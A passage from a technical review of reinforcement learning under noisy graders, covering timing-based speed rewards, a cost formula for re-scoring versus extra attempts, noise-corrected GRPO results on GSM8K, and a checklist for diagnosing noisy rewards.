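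The most encouraging results from flipping rewards probably don't apply to rewards based on timing, because they come from reversing all the rewards in a group. A slow machine doesn't turn the fastest program in a group into the slowest, and the timing errors that remain after subtracting the group average differ between attempts. The closest comparison is with the independent errors that Plesner and colleagues tested, which lowered their two models' scores by 2 to 5 points at an error rate of 10%. But each of those errors completely reversed a test result, whereas most timing errors change a reward only slightly.

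Rounding adds no randomness of its own and most resembles a tolerance. Egashira and colleagues tested a tolerance by accepting any sum within a fixed percentage of the right answer. By about training step 50, nearly every wrong attempt passed, and learning stalled well below the accuracy of clean training. J had dropped to nearly zero, although the grader had not changed. Learning from rounded speed scores can stall in the same way when all attempts round to the same score and the next score is out of reach. Accepting errors on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both, apparently because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate, even though the one-sided grader passed fewer wrong answers at the start.

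Attempts below a score floor all receive the same score, so making more attempts doesn't reveal which of them are better. Egashira and colleagues describe the same limit for a grader that rejects every answer in one subject, which means training can at best reach a plateau. Flip experiments don't test this case because right attempts remain more likely to pass than wrong ones under random flips whenever J is positive.

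## Which remedies lower the noise, and what do they cost?

Training averages out part of the grading noise if it runs long enough, but this takes computing time. A developer can spend that time running more attempts, scoring each attempt more than once, or using a better grader.

### Score again or try again?

Suppose a model makes K attempts at a task and the grader scores each of them m times. Let q be the variance of the attempts' expected scores, n the noise variance of a single score, a the cost of an attempt and s the cost of one scoring. (Earlier sections used s for ∇ log p.) Then

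cost = K × (a + m × s)

variance of the average score = (q + n/m) / K

The random variation of the undivided update is roughly proportional to this variance, as long as the attempts don't differ much in how strongly they can move the weights. A budget C pays for C / (a + m × s) attempts, so

variance = (q × a + n × s + q × s × m + n × a / m) / C

Only the last two terms depend on m. The slope of their sum is q × s − n × a / m², which is zero at

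m = √(n × a / (q × s))

Re-scoring is therefore worthwhile when the grader is noisy or attempts are expensive, but wasteful when the attempts differ widely or scoring is expensive.

The ratio n/q is about 0.5 among the seven slower programs in the first section. With n/q = 0.5, the best m is √50, or about 7, if an attempt costs 100 times as much as scoring it. If the two cost the same, the formula gives 0.7, but the best choice is 1 because every attempt needs at least one score. The table shows the variance for a fixed budget as a percentage of the variance with one scoring per attempt.

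| Scorings per attempt | Attempt costs 100 times as much as a scoring | Equal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 84% | 125% |
| 4 | 77% | 188% |
| 7 | 76% | 286% |
| 16 | 79% | 584% |

With expensive attempts, four scorings do almost as well as seven, so a rough estimate of n/q is good enough.

Accelerate Bench, where an agent can work on a program for eight hours, is close to the resource-intensive case. Liu and colleagues' re-judged GPT-6 Astra programs imply an n/q of about 0.5, though with a wide margin of error. If judging a program took five minutes, judging each one several times would be a good use of the budget.

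In the robot-arm study, writing an instruction probably takes closer to the same resources as writing and running a program. Huang and colleagues averaged five programs per instruction, and their counts imply an n/q of about 1. At that ratio, five is the best number only if writing an instruction takes 25 times the resources of writing and running a program. Each program required another language model call and a simulation, so more instructions with fewer programs each might have been a better use of resources. They also trained with one program per instruction, but they ran each version only once, which isn't enough to settle the question.

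The formula considers only variance. On hard pass-or-fail tasks, extra attempts have the further benefit of producing fewer tied groups.

### Errors that return with every scoring

Re-scoring removes only errors that are independent between scorings. If the errors in two scorings of the same attempt have correlation ρ, the noise variance of the average is n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), which never falls below n × ρ. The best number of scorings becomes

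m = √((1 − ρ) × n × a / ((q + ρ × n) × s))

In the expensive case above, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the figure from about 7 to between 4 and 5. Repeated scoring does not remove a fault in the checker, such as the one in the robot-arm study.

Timing a whole group of attempts on one machine lets shared errors cancel between attempts, but repeated timings on that machine may share errors too. One solution is to time the whole group on one machine and then again on another.

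Re-scoring can also be selective. Chambon and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, storing an estimate of each test's timing noise and rerunning a program only when its result is too close to a boundary to classify reliably. In the group of eight with a pass mark at 10% saved, this would mainly mean re-timing the 90-second and 92-second programs. The rule has to cover both sides of the mark, because rechecking only narrow passes would leave false fails uncorrected.

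### A training recipe for noisy timings

Chambon and colleagues changed several parts of GRPO at once to make it stable with speed rewards. They report separate effects for only two of the changes.

| Change | Separately measured effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Correctness up 10–25%, p₅₀ up by as much as 35%, p₃₀ by as much as 60% | More computation per update |
| Discarding attempts more than 30 steps old | Scores up 5% | Some finished attempts go to waste |
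| More attempts per task | None reported | Fewer different tasks in each batch |
| No division by the group's standard deviation | None reported | Less weight for tasks with small but real differences |

The percentages appear to be relative, so a 60% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 16%. Gains that large are well beyond the variation between runs. Larger batches improved speed more than correctness, which fits the idea that they average out timing noise. But a larger batch also contains more attempts, so at a fixed number of steps some of the gain may come from additional training.

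The 5% gain from discarding old attempts is less certain because it amounts to about 2 points of correctness or 1 point of p₃₀, close to what chance could produce between two single runs. To avoid comparing timings from different machine conditions, the researchers also kept finished attempts from waiting long in a queue and did not reuse attempts from earlier in training. Keeping the waits short left some processors idle.

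More attempts per task led to fewer tied groups and, according to the researchers, shortened the runs because the system discarded less data. They dropped the division so that one timing fluctuation in an otherwise uniform group would not get a large weight. Both reasons are plausible, but the study doesn't show how much either change contributed.

### Correcting for known error rates

*Noise-corrected GRPO* takes the grader's errors as given and adjusts the rewards of pass-or-fail tasks:

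corrected reward = (reward − false-pass rate) / J

J is 1 minus the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, J is 0.7, and the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. A right attempt passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, while the average for a wrong attempt is 0. These averages match the rewards that error-free scoring would give.

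Subtracting the group average cancels the false-pass rate in the formula, which leaves

corrected advantage = advantage / J

The paper's experiments use one pair of error rates for all tasks, so if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. This restores the average strength of the update but increases the noise by the same factor, and it doesn't separate false passes from true ones. Raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model would have the same effect.

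With GRPO's division, the correction cancels out. The paper therefore also replaces the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have:

estimated variance = variance of corrected rewards − [r̄ × b × (1 − b) + (1 − r̄) × f × (1 − f)] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's average corrected reward, f is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. The estimate is unreliable in small groups. With 30% false passes and 40% false fails, a group of five with one pass gives an estimate of zero. The size of the group's advantages then depends entirely on the algorithm's minimum divisor.

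The table gives accuracy on GSM8K without the division. AceMath is a reward model whose scores the researchers converted to pass or fail.

| Model | Grader | False passes, false fails | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips | 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 2%, 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 10%, 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
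| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips | 30%, 40% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 2%, 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

With clean rewards, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%. On programming tasks, with a reward model that passed 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised Qwen's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

The correction helped in all 22 of the main comparisons without the division, which is very unlikely to be chance, but the size of any single gain is much less certain. One set of GRPO runs kept the ordinary division and corrected only the rewards. According to the paper's own algebra, this should change nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with AceMath. Variation between runs is a better explanation for the drop than the paper's, which is that correcting the rewards alone is harmful.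 The experiments also didn't test uncorrected rewards with an equally enlarged update, so they don't show that the error rates themselves were needed.

If the estimated rates are wrong, the undivided update is off by a factor of true J / estimated J. With a true J of 0.7 and an estimate of 0.5, the update is 40% too large, but on average it still points the right way. The direction reverses only if the estimated J has the wrong sign. This result is theoretical, as the paper includes no training runs with deliberately wrong rates. With the adjusted divisor, wrong rates would also change the relative weight of different groups.

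Estimating the rates requires answers already known to be right or wrong. The researchers set aside 20% of the training questions, which gave them 747 right and 747 wrong answers on GSM8K. By their formula, a sample of this size keeps the error in J below about 24% for one reward model and 18% for the other, with 95% confidence. But they made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones, and the grader may accept a model's own mistakes more often. The rates can also change as the model learns.

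The correction helps little with timers. A timer that is right on average doesn't need it, and when there is a pass mark, the error rates depend on how close each program is to the mark.

### What better measurement costs

| Fix | Error it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate timing machines | Delays from other work on the machine | Extra machines and their upkeep |
| Longer tests | Delays that don't grow with run time | More time per scoring |
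| Timing the original program beside each attempt | Slowdowns that affect both programs | Twice as many timings |
| Fixed numerical order | Rounding differences between repeats | Typically 10–30% of training speed, or more with a reward model |

The remedy with the strongest evidence is to time programs on separate machines from the ones used for training. Chambon and colleagues cut the noise in a program's rank about fivefold this way. Training runs that timed programs on the training machines were also 4 to 8 times slower overall, because the programs competed with the model for memory and processors.

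Speed rewards may need less recalibration than the drift described earlier suggests. The researchers trained 16 models using two speed rewards and eight conversions from stored to current run times. For each reward, the choice of conversion changed the final score on a strict speed test by no more than about 3 points, similar to the variation between repeated runs. Continual recalibration during training therefore seems unnecessary while drift stays within the range they tested. Evaluation is more sensitive to the choice of conversion. Changing the conversion used to score one finished model moved its result from 41.1% to 5.8%.

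When timing delays don't grow with run time, lengthening a test reduces noise more than repeating it. Suppose a test takes 0.1 seconds and its timing error is 0.01 seconds, or 10%. Running it four times and averaging halves the error to 5%. A single test four times as long takes about the same total time and reduces the error to 2.5%. If the error grows in proportion to run time, a longer test doesn't lower the percentage error, but repetition still does.

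In the same study, adding longer tests increased total training time by about 25%, and rewarding speed on those tests changed it by less than 5%. The speed-trained model still did better for about the same training time. Its p₃₀ was 17.6% after 7,000 steps, compared with 7.7% after 10,000 steps of ordinary correctness training.

Timing the original program beside each attempt is riskier, because it adds noise unless the two errors are strongly correlated, and those in Chun's pairs were not. Timing the attempt twice instead would lower an independent error of 3% to 2.1%, so it makes sense to measure the correlation before timing in pairs. Timing the original program only once per group takes less time, and all attempts in the group then share the same baseline error.

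Fixing the random seeds, the order of requests and the order of arithmetic operations makes repeated runs identical. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe how to do this in verl, a software library for reinforcement learning. The method slows training, and using a reward model slows it further because the model then has to process one request at a time. They recommend the setting only for debugging, testing software changes and research. It doesn't cover agents that use tools over several turns, because the tools' response times vary.

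The setting can turn a language-model judge's grading noise into scoring distortion without making its verdicts more accurate. It also can't make a timer give the same reading every time.

### Where to start

For someone who suspects a noisy reward, the evidence supports this order of work:

1. Re-score about 40 finished attempts from several groups, under the same load as in training, and compare the noise with the differences within each group. Larson's humour grader seemed far more repeatable when it handled one request at a time than when it handled 200.
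2. Score an unchanged program, a known good solution and a wrong one. Re-scoring alone would not have exposed the faulty checker in the robot-arm study.
3. Rerun or exclude attempts that failed because of the infrastructure. In the group of eight, a single crash made the best program look like the worst.
4. Move timing to separate machines and lengthen very short tests. Chambon and colleagues measured a large drop in noise from the separate machines, and the arithmetic of fixed delays favours longer tests.
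5. If scores are continuous, try training without the division by the group's standard deviation. This costs almost nothing, and it helped Li, Zhang and colleagues, although their scores came from a reward model rather than a timer.
6. Enlarge the batch, which had the largest separately measured effect in the timing recipe. Then use the cost formula to decide whether to score each attempt more than once.
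7. Repeat the training run before crediting any change. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, two runs that should have been equivalent finished 3.7 points apart.
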